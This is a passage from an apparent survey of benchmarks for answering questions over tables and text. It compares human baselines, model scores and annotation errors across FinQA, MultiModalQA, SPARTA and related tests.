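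### Experts and crowd workers

To find out how well people do on FinQA, Chen and colleagues hired two finance professionals who had not written any of the questions and asked them to answer a sample of 200. Their average execution accuracy was 91.2%. Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, who had good approval records but were not required to have a background in finance, averaged 50.7% on the same sample. The two professionals agreed on about 93% of the answers, and the crowd workers agreed on only about 60%.

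FinQANet, at 61.2%, scored about ten points above the crowd workers and thirty points below the financial experts. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference between the two groups came from financial knowledge and how much from care, since both received $2 a question and the crowd workers may have hurried. A paper that compared FinQANet only with the crowd workers could have claimed in 2021 that the model had passed "human performance".

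The human scores for the other tests came from quite different groups as well.

| Test | Who answered | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HybridQA | Crowd workers | 500 | 88.2 EM |
| TAT-QA | Annotators for the test, with finance training | 301 | 84.1 EM |
| FinQA | Two finance professionals | 200 | 91.2% execution accuracy |
| FinQA | Crowd workers | 200 | 50.7% execution accuracy |
| MultiHiertt | Two professionals | 60 | 83.1 EM |

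Crowd workers did well on HybridQA because reading a Wikipedia biography takes no training. On FinQA they often didn't know which numbers to combine. TAT-QA's human score comes from the same kind of people who wrote its questions, which probably helped, although Zhu and colleagues say they still lost marks on tedious calculations. MultiHiertt's professionals had three hours to answer 60 questions, and with so few questions the margin of error is about nine points either way.

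### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Current models do far better on these tests than the systems of 2021 and 2022. *FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, May 2026) tested 31 models on FinQA and TAT-QA. Some of its results are below, with scores for the original systems and for people.

| Year | Model or system | FinQA | TAT-QA | MultiHiertt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | FinQANet, TagOp and MT2Net | 61.2 | 50.1 | 36.2 |
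| 2025 | Khatuya and colleagues, with GPT-4 | 75.3 | | |
| 2026 | Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 92.2 | |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 80.3 | 94.2 | |
| 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.7 | 95.9 | |
| 2026 | MoCA-Agent, with Qwen3.6-27B | 78.3 | | 71.2 |
| | Finance-trained people | 91.2 | 84.1 | 83.1 |

The columns use different scoring methods, and MoCA-Agent's MultiHiertt score is for the development set. On TAT-QA, Stanishevskii and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were correct, which gave a score of 95.9, while human answers had to match the reference exactly. The scores therefore don't show that the model beats people by twelve points. People scored 90.8 on F1.

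Even so, TAT-QA is largely solved. Qwen3-8B, a small model, is within four points of the best score, which leaves little room to distinguish models. Stanishevskii and colleagues found the same on a pool of TAT-QA, FinQA and a conversational version of FinQA, where four Qwen3 models of very different sizes scored between 85.1% and 87.0%. On harder questions in the style of professional exams, the same models scored between 68.9% and 83.8%.

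FinQA is harder to judge. Several strong models score just below the best in that study, which reached 82.7%, more than eight points below the professionals. Some of the gap probably comes from the test, since Park and colleagues found errors in 17 of 100 FinQA questions they checked. One of the FinQA paper's examples has a doubtful reference answer. The question asks for the net change in a company's tax positions in 2014. The table shows an increase of 53,818 and a decrease of 36,528, so the change is 17,290, which is also the difference between the opening and closing balances. The reference program then adds 157 for interest and penalties. But 157 is the amount owed at the end of the year, down from 242 a year earlier, not the change during the year.

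Scores on FinQA also depend on how answers are marked, because its reference answers are decimal fractions where models usually write percentages. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses a marker that accepts an answer within 2% of the reference under any of five conventions for scale. Between 58% and 61% of the FinQA answers it marked as correct needed this allowance. A strict marker would have rejected them, but a lenient one may also accept answers with real scale errors, which are among the mistakes these tests were built to catch.

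On MultiHiertt, MoCA-Agent scores 71.2%, almost double MT2Net's score but about twelve points below the professionals'. It uses a fairly small model, though, and a stronger one might close much of that gap.

Newer tests use larger files. *FinSheet-Bench* (March 2026) tests models on financial spreadsheets. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall, at 82.4%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 80% overall but only 55% on a file that covers 152 companies, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82%.

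Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asks 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports, some over 700 pages long. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.4%, and people scored 82.8%. The people had several weeks, no time pressure and instructions to check every answer, so Spörer considers their score a best case for human reliability.

But the comparison favours the model. Each model received five excerpts that a simple search had picked from the report, and its score leaves out the questions for which the search missed necessary information. The people had to find everything themselves, and their score includes the questions where they missed something. Across the twenty models, the search caused 48.9% of the 20,682 wrong answers, or about 17% of all answers if every model answered every question. Counting search failures at that rate against Claude Opus 4.6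 would lower its score to roughly 73%, well below the people. A better search would recover some of that loss.

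## Choosing a source and chaining sources: ManyModalQA and MultiModalQA

A system that answers questions from several kinds of source has to work out which source holds a fact, and sometimes has to use a fact from one source when reading another. HybridQA and the financial tests mix these two abilities. ManyModalQA and MultiModalQA, which add images to tables and text, help to separate them. Every ManyModalQA question can be answered from a single source, but the wording doesn't reveal which one. More than a third of the questions in MultiModalQA require combining sources.

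### Questions that hide their source

*MANYMODALQA* (Hannan, Jain and Bansal, 2020) contains 10,190 questions about Wikipedia pages, all with one-word answers. The researchers told crowd workers that a robot would try to answer the questions, and asked them to fool it by making the right source hard to guess. One worker asked, "What color stone is the exterior of the church made from?" The answer is in the text, although the question sounds like it is about a photograph. The researchers also tried to collect questions that needed all three sources, but crowd workers found these too hard to write.

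The ManyModalQA system starts with a selector, a small network that reads only the question and predicts whether the answer is in text, a table or an image. The question then goes to a reader for that kind of source. The selector was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% on a mixture of questions from three older tests, so the workers who wrote the ManyModalQA questions hid the source fairly well.

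| System | Correct answers on the test set |
|---|---|
| All three readers, with a vote | 21.1% |
| Selector, then one reader | 39.7% |
| Right source given, then one reader | 46.3% |
| People | 91.6% |

The voting system ran every available reader and returned any answer that two of them agreed on, or a random one if none agreed. It did worst despite having all the evidence, because it had no good way to choose among the readers' answers.

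Perfect selection would have added 6.5 points, about an eighth of the gap between the system and people, so most of the errors in 2020 came from the readers. Hannan and colleagues later replaced the image reader with a stronger one, which raised accuracy on image questions from 27.2% to 37.1%, a bigger gain than perfect selection would have brought on those questions.

### Building long questions out of short ones

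In *MULTIMODALQA*, Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2021) used a program to build cross-source questions from single-source ones, instead of asking crowd workers to invent them. They started with Wikipedia tables, then linked images and text to the people, films and other things named in the cells. Crowd workers wrote the image questions, a program generated the table questions from templates, and the text questions came from existing datasets such as Natural Questions.

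One of the finished questions asks when the original performer of "Sweet Child of Mine" played a concert at US Bank Stadium. It combines two simpler questions:

1. A text question asks who originally sang "Sweet Child of Mine". The answer is Guns N' Roses.
2. A table question asks when Guns N' Roses played at US Bank Stadium. The answer is July 30, 2017.

The program replaces the band's name in the table question with the text question. The name becomes the bridge, so the question is directional.

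The program can also *intersect* two questions, keeping only the answers they share, which makes a parallel question, or *compare* two things by a number or date in the table. For example, one comparison question is whether Chelsea or the club that sings "You'll Never Walk Alone" ranked higher in a 2007 list of football clubs by income. Crowd workers then rewrote the program's clumsy sentences in ordinary English, at an average cost of 33 cents a question.

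This produced 29,918 questions of 16 types, and 35.7% of the questions are cross-source. Talmor and colleagues admit that the mix of questions doesn't come from a natural source. But because a program built the questions, the data include the bridge and the order of the steps, which researchers had to guess for HybridQA.

They also read 50 of the composed questions to look for shortcuts. Three had only one plausible answer of the right type in the evidence, and another had a redundant part. The other 46 needed more than one hop.

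### Picking one source or passing a result on

Both of Talmor and colleagues' main systems start with a classifier that assigns the question to one of the 16 types. The classifier was right about 91% of the time, so the wording of a MultiModalQA question usually shows which sources matter.

The routing system, *AutoRouting*, uses the predicted type only to choose the source that should contain the final answer, then gives a reader the whole question and that one source. For the Guns N' Roses question, it should choose the table. The table reader would then have to identify the song's singer without another source, or guess among the stadium's concerts.

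*ImplicitDecomp* treats the question type as a short program that lists the sources in order. For the same question, the text reader goes first. It receives the question, its type, the hop number and the paragraphs, and should return "Guns N' Roses". The table reader then receives the question with the band's name added, and picks the date. The system is "implicit" because each reader learns which part of the question concerns it, without the system ever writing out the two simpler questions.

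These are the F1 scores on the test set, using a version of F1 that also handles answers with several items.

| | Single-source questions | Cross-source questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, no evidence | 17.0 | 19.5 | 18.0 |
| AutoRouting | 57.1 | 38.2 | 49.5 |
| ImplicitDecomp | 58.8 | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| People | 92.5 | 90.1 | 91.2 |

Both systems have access to every source, and they score within two points of each other when one source is enough. When a question needs more than one, passing a result between readers adds 13.5 points. Access to all the sources therefore doesn't ensure that a system can chain them, and later tests of agents that search the web and query databases also suggest this.

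The model's intermediate answers support this reading. On cross-source questions, ImplicitDecomp's F1 was 63.9 when it got the first hop right and 37.4 when it got the first hop wrong. The second score is almost the same as the 38.2 of the routing system, which never looks for a bridge.

A score of 37 or 38 without a bridge is still high, and it varies with how the program built the question. On composed questions like the one about Guns N' Roses, ImplicitDecomp scored 62.3 on the first hop and 50.8 on the final answer. On comparisons it scored 55.7 and 61.1, and on intersections 33.5 and 55.1. A final score above the first-hop score means the model often reached the answer without the intended steps. Comparisons are easy to guess because they have only two candidates, one of which is usually named in the question.

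The 13.5-point gap is an imperfect measure of chaining for two reasons. Talmor and colleagues trained ImplicitDecomp's readers on intermediate answers as well as final ones, but did not do the same for AutoRouting's. AutoRouting also never gives its reader two sources together. The experiment lacks a system that reads all the sources at once without instructions about hops, which would show how much access to all the sources helps on its own.

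### The human score

Nine expert annotators answered 145 questions, using a screen that let them switch between the table, the images and ten paragraphs. Talmor and colleagues don't say how many of the questions were cross-source, but the reported percentages fit 79 cross-source and 66 single-source questions. On the cross-source questions, the annotators scored 84.8 EM (with a margin of error of about eight points) and 90.1 F1.

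Talmor and colleagues then checked the answers by hand. They judged 137 (94.5%) to be identical or equivalent to the reference, attributed 1 (0.7%) to a faulty question, and counted 7 (4.8%) as human errors, which they explained by fatigue from reading so much material.

People's F1 fell from 91.2 to 84.8 when they had to search all of Wikipedia instead of using the evidence provided. OTT-QA has no human score, so this drop is a useful hint about how much harder people find a question when they aren't given the table.

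### Current models on the same tests

*MMAPG* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-3-70B, a general model, plan each step as it went and return to an earlier point after a dead end. With no training on MultiModalQA, the system scored 65.0 F1 on cross-source questions and 75.4 on single-source ones. Removing the planning lowered the score by 11.8 points on multi-hop questions but only 2.9 on single-hop ones, a pattern similar to the difference between the two 2021 systems.

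Mezzi, Massacci and colleagues (2026) come closer to the missing experiment in *EDMA*. They gave newer models every source at once and asked for an answer, either directly or with step-by-step reasoning, and compared this with their own method, EDMA, which makes the chain explicit. EDMA lists the conditions an answer must meet, checks every paragraph, table row and image against each one, then uses what it finds in one source to filter another.

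One question asks which state among an airline's destinations has a tall metal arch on a river. A photograph of the arch narrows the table of destinations to St. Louis, and the answer is Missouri. To choose among possible chains, EDMA measures how sharply each one separates the candidates. If a share p of the items passes the filter, the measure is

H = 1 − (p² + (1 − p)²),

the chance that two items picked at random fall on different sides. A filter that keeps one item in ten scores 0.18, while one that keeps half scores 0.50, and EDMA prefers the lowest. The measure is symmetrical, though, so a nearly useless filter that keeps nine items in ten also scores 0.18.

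The table gives the percentage of MultiModalQA answers that a model judge accepted. In the last column, EDMA still filters each source but can't pass results from one source to another.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | EDMA | EDMA, nothing passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.7 | 87.4 | 88.9 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.1 | 79.9 | 83.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.7 | 64.4 | 80.5 | 65.5 |
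| Nemotron Nano 12B | 52.3 | 57.1 | 75.1 | 56.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gains only 1.5 points from EDMA over plain step-by-step reasoning, at about four times the cost and with some 165 model calls per question. Nemotron, a much smaller model, gains 18 points. A strong model given all the sources seems to do most of the chaining by itself. GPT-5.2's step-by-step score is oddly low, which may be related to the 1,000-token limit on every reply.

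Blocking the passing of results lowered scores by an average of 14.4 points across six models. Mezzi and colleagues estimate that about 35% of questions strictly need more than one source. If the whole drop came from those questions, scores on them fell by about 41 points.

They also report that EDMA chose the right kinds of source for 93% to 98% of questions, depending on the model, but combined them correctly for only 70% to 91%. Combining is the last step before the answer, so its success rate is bound to track the final scores. Even when EDMA answered incorrectly, though, it had usually chosen the right kinds of source.

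ManyModalQA looks close to solved. When answering directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.0% and Kimi K2.5 scored 93.5%, as graded by the model judge. People scored 91.6% in 2020. Judging by the scores, the sample was probably 200 questions or fewer, so these differences mean little, but the 52-point gap between models and people in 2020 has closed.

### The same pages as text and as images

Newer tests use whole documents. *DocHop-QA* (Park, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) has 11,379 questions on biomedical articles, most of which draw on more than one article. The answers are several paragraphs long, so the scores use ROUGE-L, which rewards the longest run of words, not necessarily adjacent, that two answers share in the same order. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that can read images, got these scores:

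| Evidence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Question only | 9.6 |
| Page images | 21.0 |
| Text of the pages | 28.8 |
| Text and page images | 32.1 |
| Only the excerpts behind the answer | 38.2 |

This is not quite the controlled experiment that HybridQA lacked, because the text was extracted from the same pages as the images and the two inputs largely repeat each other. The 3.3-point gain from adding images shows the value of a second view of the page, including its layout, but is not evidence that the questions need both tables and text. About three-quarters of the questions ask for paragraphs only.

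Not every model does better with both text and images. InternVL2, an older model, fell from 19.6 with text alone to 16.5 with both, and Qwen2.5-VL did best with images alone. Similarly, *Text, Pixels, or Both?* found in September 2026 that on 19% to 25% of questions, only one of the text and image versions of the documents led to a right answer. Choosing the right version for every question could therefore add at most about 12 points over always using the version that does better overall.

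The question-only score of 9.6 shows that the model couldn't produce the answers from memory or stock scientific phrases. A model could still answer by reading one article and ignoring the other, a shortcut that matters more in a multi-hop test.

Park, Pyeon and colleagues also compared the model with people on 50 questions. The model scored 28.2 with excerpts chosen by a search and 48.5 with the correct excerpts, while people with the full documents scored 58.6. People scored low mostly because two good long answers can differ so much in wording.

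### Evidence in tables

In *BRIDGE*, Xiang, Han and Ding (2026) sorted results by where the main evidence was. Their test has 11,857 questions on 262 computer science papers, and a language model, Qwen-Plus, scores each answer from 0 to 5. These are the average scores on their main measure.

| Model | Text | Table | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.63 | 4.10 | 4.54 |
| Gemma-3 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 4.36 |
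| Gemini-3 | 4.25 | 3.37 | 4.07 |
| Qwen3 | 3.50 | 3.49 | 3.68 |

Three of the four models did clearly worse on tables than on text, with Gemini-3 dropping the most, by 0.88 points. Qwen3 scored the same on both and slightly higher on figures, but its text scores were so low that they had less room to fall.

Scores on tables may be low partly because of the type of question asked. ChatGPT-5 scored lowest on comparison questions, at 3.69, against 4.77 on questions about causes. Comparisons in BRIDGE are mostly between numbers, which scientific papers tend to put in tables. Xiang and colleagues don't break down the scores by question type and evidence type together, so the difficulty of comparisons could explain some of the lower scores on tables. ChatGPT-5 scored about the same on two-hop questions (4.43) as on longer ones (4.42).

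Part of the difficulty does lie in reading the table, at least when it is an image. In *MERIT*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on FinQA by pairing the same language model with each of two visual encoders, which turn images into vectors. Accuracy was 57.8% with an ordinary encoder and 72.2% with one given extra training on documents and tables. When they supplied the facts needed for each question, the scores were 79.8% and 79.6%, so the model still got about a fifth of the questions wrong with either encoder. The better encoder helped the model get the right numbers from the page but did not improve how it used them.

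## SPARTA: longer chains, larger tables and an audit of older tests

Most of the tests so far ask short questions about small tables. HybridQA's tables average 15.7 rows, and only about 1% of its questions need a calculation such as a count. A real database may have thousands of rows, and a question about it may combine several conditions with an average or a maximum. Park and colleagues at POSTECH, a South Korean university, released SPARTA in February 2026 to test systems on such questions. Like MultiModalQA, SPARTA builds its questions with a program, but it writes a database query first and the question last, so running the query gives the reference answer.

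### A database behind the text

A database query can't run on prose, so SPARTA needs a copy of the text's facts in table form. For basketball, Park and colleagues used RotoWire, a collection of written reports on NBA games with tables of the facts in each report. They put these tables into one database with six public tables on players, salaries, awards, drafts and teams. The system under test gets the six public tables and the written reports, but not the RotoWire tables.

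SPARTA also includes versions about films and hospital records. These were built in the opposite direction, by starting with ordinary tables and turning some of them into sentences with fixed templates. No fact appears in both the tables and the text.

The language model Llama-3.1-70B then writes the queries. Many are *nested*, which means one query contains another and uses its result. SPARTA counts each such link as a hop, and the researchers choose the number of hops in advance. The model writes and runs the innermost query first, then wraps the next query around it and runs that.

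Sometimes the new condition leaves the query with no results. In the paper's example, no players were born in 1980 or later and earn more than $800,000. The program removes conditions, starting with the latest, until the query returns some players, here John, Sam and Tom. A database tool then reports which condition had excluded them. All three earn between $600,000 and $700,000, so the model rewrites only the salary condition, lowering the threshold to $600,000. Generating 600 nested queries took 4,722 calls to the model with this repair step and 8,253 without it.

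Finally, a language model turns each query into an English question, and three computer science graduate students check and correct the wording. Checking 3,300 questions took 1,493 minutes, or about 27 seconds each, whereas HybridQA's workers needed about two minutes to write each question. The released test has 1,130 questions in each of the three domains.

### One question as a tree

One basketball question asks for the maximum height among players who played for the Trail Blazers on a salary over $2,800,000 and scored more than 20 points in at least one game. The paper shows the evidence for four players.

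| Player | Salary and team (table) | Points in one game (report) | Height (table) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyers Leonard | $3,075,880, Trail Blazers | 24 | 85 inches |
| Robin Lopez | $5,904,261, Trail Blazers | 21 | 84 inches |
| Ed Davis | $6,352,531, Trail Blazers | 11 | |
| Aaron Brooks | $3,250,000, Kings | 23 | |

The query is a tree with two branches. One branch finds well-paid Trail Blazers in the salary table, excluding Brooks. The other finds players with more than 20 points in the game reports, excluding Davis. Leonard and Lopez are in both lists, and the top of the tree looks up their heights and returns the larger, 85 inches.

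The two branches are parallel, and the last step is directional. This tree has a *depth* of one, since its branches contain no further queries, and a *breadth* of two.

The simplest trees have one branch. POSTECH's *About SPARTA* explains a question about point guards drafted between 2000 and 2005 who made more than four three-pointers, more than eight field goals and more than one steal in a game. A table lists the point guards, and the reports show that Chris Paul had such a game. The bridge here is a list of names, so a system has to check reports about every player on it, whereas the bridge in most HybridQA questions is a single name.

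In deeper trees, each step depends on the one before. For example, one question asks which centres taller than the average point guard drafted after 1990 had more than eight rebounds in a game. A system must compute the average height, find the taller centres, and then check their rebounds in the reports.

This question is flawed because a system could skip the first hop, take every centre and get nearly the same answer. The average is 73.9 inches, or about 6 feet 2, and almost no professional centre is that short. SPARTA's program makes sure that each query returns something, but Park and colleagues describe no check that each condition changes the result. An easy check would be to delete each condition in turn and rerun the query.

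Many SPARTA questions don't require both tables and text. About 45% of the queries are not nested and appear to read a single table, so their questions need only the tables or only the text. One such question asks who won the MVP award in the 1986 season. Of the paper's twenty sample questions, ten seem to need both sources, seven only tables and three only text. An overall SPARTA score therefore combines results on cross-source and single-source questions.

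### Scores with GPT-5

Park and colleagues tested two systems with GPT-5. ODYSSEY picks out rows and passages for the model to read, and HProPro has the model write a program. When a system had to find its own evidence, they used the search from HELIOS, the strongest retriever on OTT-QA. The table gives F1 scores, and its last column shows the same system's score on an older test, which is HybridQA when the evidence is given and OTT-QA when the system has to find it.

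| System | Evidence | Basketball | Films | Hospital | Average | Older test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODYSSEY with GPT-5 | Given | 28.4 | 24.2 | 54.2 | 35.6 | 69.5 |
| HProPro with GPT-5 | Given | 33.1 | 47.1 | 41.0 | 40.4 | 70.5 |
| HELIOS search, HProPro with GPT-5 | To be found | 19.0 | 21.6 | 27.3 | 22.6 | 56.0 |
| HELIOS search, reader trained on OTT-QA | To be found | 6.9 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 11.6 | 65.2 |

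With the evidence given, both systems scored at least 30 points below their HybridQA results. Table size seems to explain much of ODYSSEY's drop. It scored about twice as high on the hospital questions, where the tables have 200 rows, as in the other two domains, where tables have thousands. HProPro's program can loop over a long table, and its scores show no such pattern.

The trained reader scored 9 points higher than HProPro on OTT-QA but 11 points lower on SPARTA. Half of SPARTA's questions involve an operation such as a count, a maximum or an average, and the reader's training data contained very few of those. Trained systems' lead on HybridQA and OTT-QA may therefore not extend to other kinds of question.

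Nesting explains only part of the gap. HProPro averaged 34.5 in the paper's breakdown of nested queries. If that breakdown covers all the nested questions, HProPro's overall score of 40.4 implies a score of about 47 on the rest. Those questions have no hop from one table to another, yet its score on them would still be about 23 points lower than on HybridQA.

Long lists are one likely reason. Answering a simple question such as "Which players scored more than 15 points and had more than 5 rebounds in a game?" means going through thousands of reports without missing anyone. Park and colleagues examined 100 errors made when the evidence was provided and found that missing data caused 48%, mistakes in analysing the data 31%, misread questions 18%, and the wrong table or column 3%.

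One failure shows several of these problems together. The question asks for the shooting percentages of teams whose arena has 19,000 to 20,000 seats and that scored more than 100 points in a game. The reference answer is 55, 42, 57, 62 and 53. The model answered 55, 42, 57 and 37. It missed the Mavericks and the Knicks, and took 37 from a sentence saying that the Nuggets had held *their opponents* to 37%. The Nuggets scored 94 points in that game, so they shouldn't have been in the list. The answer scores 0 on exact match and 67 on F1.

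### Deeper and wider trees

Park and colleagues also compared trees of different shapes. They report how far F1 fell from a tree with one branch and one level.

| New shape | HProPro | ODYSSEY |
|---|---|---|
| Three branches, one level | −25.2% | −27.5% |
| One branch, three levels | −47.2% | −49.9% |

Both new shapes have three hops, but three hops in a row lower the score about twice as much as three side by side. If each added level lowered the score by the same proportion, a level would lower it by 27% to 29% and a branch by about 14%. In the error-compounding formula, this means the systems keep a little over 70% of their score at each further step down a chain. HopPG's retriever does much better, choosing its next source correctly 90% of the time, but SPARTA's steps are harder and F1 is not a probability.

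Branches probably reduce accuracy less than longer chains do because one branch can correct another's mistakes. In the Trail Blazers question, the scoring branch returns Aaron Brooks, but the salary branch removes him. Taking the maximum can also hide a mistake. If a system missed Lopez's 21 points, it would still answer 85 inches because Leonard is taller. A mistake at the bottom of a chain has no other branch to correct it and affects every step above.

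HProPro's score also depended on what the inner query did. It scored 40.0 when the inner query only returned a list of names to match, 33.7 when it computed a figure such as an average, and 30.8 when it had to run separately for each row of the outer query. When the inner query had to compute a figure separately for each outer row, as in finding players who earn more than the average for their own team, the score was 25.6.

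Questions with a negative condition scored 28.7. One of these asks for the most points that a player weighing under 180 pounds scored in a game with more than five rebounds and five steals. There must also be "no record" of the player being a centre over 90 inches tall, born after 1970 and drafted ninth. GPT-5's program applied the negation only to the centre's height and required the other two facts, so it considered only players drafted ninth. Hardly any player is both over 90 inches tall and under 180 pounds, so a system that ignored the whole condition would almost certainly have found the right answer, 19.

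Awkward wording doesn't seem to explain the low scores. When people rephrased 100 questions without changing their meaning, HProPro's F1 went from 45.2 to 45.0.

### Tables only, or tables and text

Park and colleagues also compared questions that need only tables with questions that need tables and text. The scores are F1.

| System with GPT-5 | Tables only | Tables and text | Drop in points | Relative drop |
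|---|---|---|---|---|
| HProPro | 45.2 | 16.3 | 28.9 | 63.9% |
| ODYSSEY | 39.2 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 27.0% |

The paper's text reports a 23.0% drop for ODYSSEY and describes it as steeper than HProPro's, but the scores in the paper give a drop of 27.0%, less than half of HProPro's.

HProPro scores higher on questions about tables alone, but ODYSSEY scores 12 points higher on questions that also need the text. This is probably because HProPro's way of reading suits HybridQA, where a name leads to one short biography. In SPARTA, a player's name can lead to many game reports, any of which may be the relevant one.

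The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of needing both sources. A question that needs both must have at least one hop, while the table-only group may include questions with none. If it does, some of the drop comes from nesting. HProPro's score on nested questions was about 13 points lower than its estimated score on the others. Nesting could therefore explain less than half of HProPro's drop, but all of ODYSSEY's 10.6-point drop if it affects ODYSSEY similarly. A fairer comparison would use table-only and cross-source questions with trees of the same shape.

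The comparison also lacks questions that need only text, so it can't show whether HProPro has trouble combining tables and text or has trouble with the reports themselves.

### Faults in the older tests

Park and colleagues argue that tests written by hand contain too many mistakes. To measure this, they inspected 100 random development questions from each of four older tests. The question counts below are converted from the paper's percentages.

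| Test | Any fault | One source is enough | Answer incomplete | Answer wrong or underivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridQA | 21 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| MultiHiertt | 26 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| TAT-QA | 30 | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| FinQA | 17 | 7 | 0 | 10 |

The paper's main comparison lists 27 faults for FinQA instead of 17, but the breakdown works out to whole numbers of questions only if there are 17. The comparison also lists 21% for OTT-QA without a breakdown, a figure probably carried over from HybridQA.

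These faults have different effects. When a table and a passage both state the fact, the reference answer is still correct, but the question doesn't require both sources. In a sample of 100 HybridQA questions, about 11% had this fault despite the filters that Chen and colleagues applied. The true share could be from about 6% to 19%.

In TAT-QA, 29 of the 30 faults are of this kind. This fits the earlier suspicion that TAT-QA labels questions as "mixed" too freely.

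In HybridQA, 5 questions had several correct answers but only one was recorded, and another 5 had a recorded answer that was wrong or didn't follow from the evidence. A system that answers these ten questions correctly may be marked wrong on all of them.

### What faulty answers do to the human score

This changes how to read the human score of 88.2 exact match (EM) on HybridQA. Suppose a share f of the questions have faulty reference answers. If a person or system scores s on the sound questions and matches the faulty references at a rate m, its reported score E is

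E = (1 − f) × s + f × m.

If f is 10% and m is zero, a perfect reader would score 90. People scored 88.2, so they would have scored 98.0 on the sound questions (88.2 / 0.9). Faulty answers would then account for 10 of the 11.8 points that people lost.

That is probably too generous to people, who also seem to have lost several marks over wording. They came from the same marketplace as the question writers, and may have misread a table in the same way or happened to give the one answer that was recorded. If they matched half of the faulty references, they would score about 92 on the sound questions.

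Faulty answers lower the scores of models as well as people, so they don't imply that the gap between the two is smaller than it looks. The table shows the gap on sound questions for HProPro with GPT-5, assuming that 10% of answers are faulty.

| Assumption | People | HProPro with GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as reported, all questions | 88.2 | 59.7 | 28.5 |
| Neither matches any faulty answer | 98.0 | 66.3 | 31.7 |
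| People match half, the model none | 92.4 | 66.3 | 26.1 |
| People match all, the model none | 86.9 | 66.3 | 20.6 |

If people and the model lose the same marks to faulty reference answers, the gap between them on sound questions is slightly larger than the reported one. In the case most favourable to the model, the gap is still about 20 points. Faulty reference answers therefore limit HybridQA scores to roughly 90, but they can't explain most of the gap between this system and people.

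The estimate rests on ten questions, so a true rate between about 5% and 17% would be compatible with it. The sample also came from the development questions, while people answered test questions. Park and colleagues had an interest in finding faults in the tests they hoped to improve on, but Agarwal and colleagues, who had no rival test to promote, traced a similar number of errors to the dataset, 7 in their sample of 100.

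The ceiling matters more on FinQA, where the best models are closer to human scores. Ten wrong reference answers in 100 would limit a perfect solver to about 90. The finance professionals scored 91.2, so they must have either repeated some of the test's mistakes or had a sample with fewer of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.7, so a better model could gain at most about seven points before reaching the ceiling.

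### When corrections change the ranking

Correcting a test can also change which system looks best. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) checked questions from two text-to-SQL tests and found faults in 52.8% of those from BIRD and 62.8% of those from Spider 2.0-Snow. One BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query also counts kindergarten.

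They then corrected 100 randomly chosen BIRD questions and re-ran 16 systems on them. Scores changed by between −7% and +31%, and some systems moved up or down nine places. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The systems' ranking on the corrected questions correlated only weakly (0.32) with their ranking on the originals.

Faulty answers therefore affect some systems more than others, contrary to the simplest version of the HybridQA estimate. But the share of faulty answers limits the effect, and that share is about 10% in HybridQA, compared with more than half in BIRD. The effect could reorder HybridQA systems that are a few points apart but could not explain a 30-point difference.

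*Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026) found that every model it tested scored higher on WikiTableQuestions, an older table-only test, after clearly wrong reference answers were corrected. This is weaker evidence, because questions were first flagged when two of the models agreed with each other but not with the reference answer. Correcting those answers was almost certain to raise the models' scores.

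### SPARTA's own answers

Park and colleagues found no faults in a sample of 100 of SPARTA's own questions, though that result is compatible with a fault rate of around 3%. SPARTA's construction rules out one kind of fault, since no fact appears in both the tables and the text, but it doesn't guarantee that an English question means the same thing as the query that produced its answer. BIRD's reference answers also come from queries, and Jin and Zhu found faults in more than half of them, even though BIRD's makers had used independent annotators and expert review. SPARTA's reviewers spent about 27 seconds on each question.

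Two of the paper's sample questions are doubtful. One asks which Western Conference teams faced the Celtics more than once in the Finals, but the query counts only Finals that the Celtics won, which may not change the answer. The other asks for centres who were drafted in the first round and won a defensive award, and the reference answer includes Ben Wallace, who was never drafted. The database presumably has this wrong, so a system that relied on its knowledge of basketball instead of the tables might lose the mark.

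### How much the low scores show

A program generates SPARTA's questions, and some sound unnatural. One asks for players with a lane agility time over 11.5 seconds, a three-quarter sprint under 3.35 seconds, more than 10 field goals and more than 8 rebounds in a game. Human raters scored the nested queries more than twice as high for naturalness as queries made by filling in templates, but template queries are easy to beat. SPARTA scores measure how well systems handle many conditions at once, not how often people ask such questions.

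Sportswriters wrote the basketball reports, but templates produced the text about films and hospitals, so the same kind of fact always appears in the same words. HProPro did worst on basketball, as one would expect if real prose is harder, but ODYSSEY did slightly worse on films than on basketball. The domains differ in too many other ways for the scores to show how much the templates matter.

The two systems were a poor fit for the task. They were designed for HybridQA, which has one small table per question, and Park and colleagues changed them only slightly, adding links between matching cells of related tables to ODYSSEY's graph and giving HProPro a list of tables instead of one. Neither system can run a database query over all the tables, the obvious way to answer questions that began as database queries. The score of 40.4 therefore reflects the limits of these two designs more than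 what a current model could do with a database and a search tool.

There is no human score either. People checked the questions, rated how natural they sounded and rephrased some of them, but nobody answered them from the tables and reports. Answering a single question by hand could take hours, and a person would probably miss a few names in a long list too. The 30-point drop from HybridQA therefore shows that SPARTA is harder for these systems, but not how far they are from human performance.

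## Databases and web search: HybridDeepResearch and HybridResearcher

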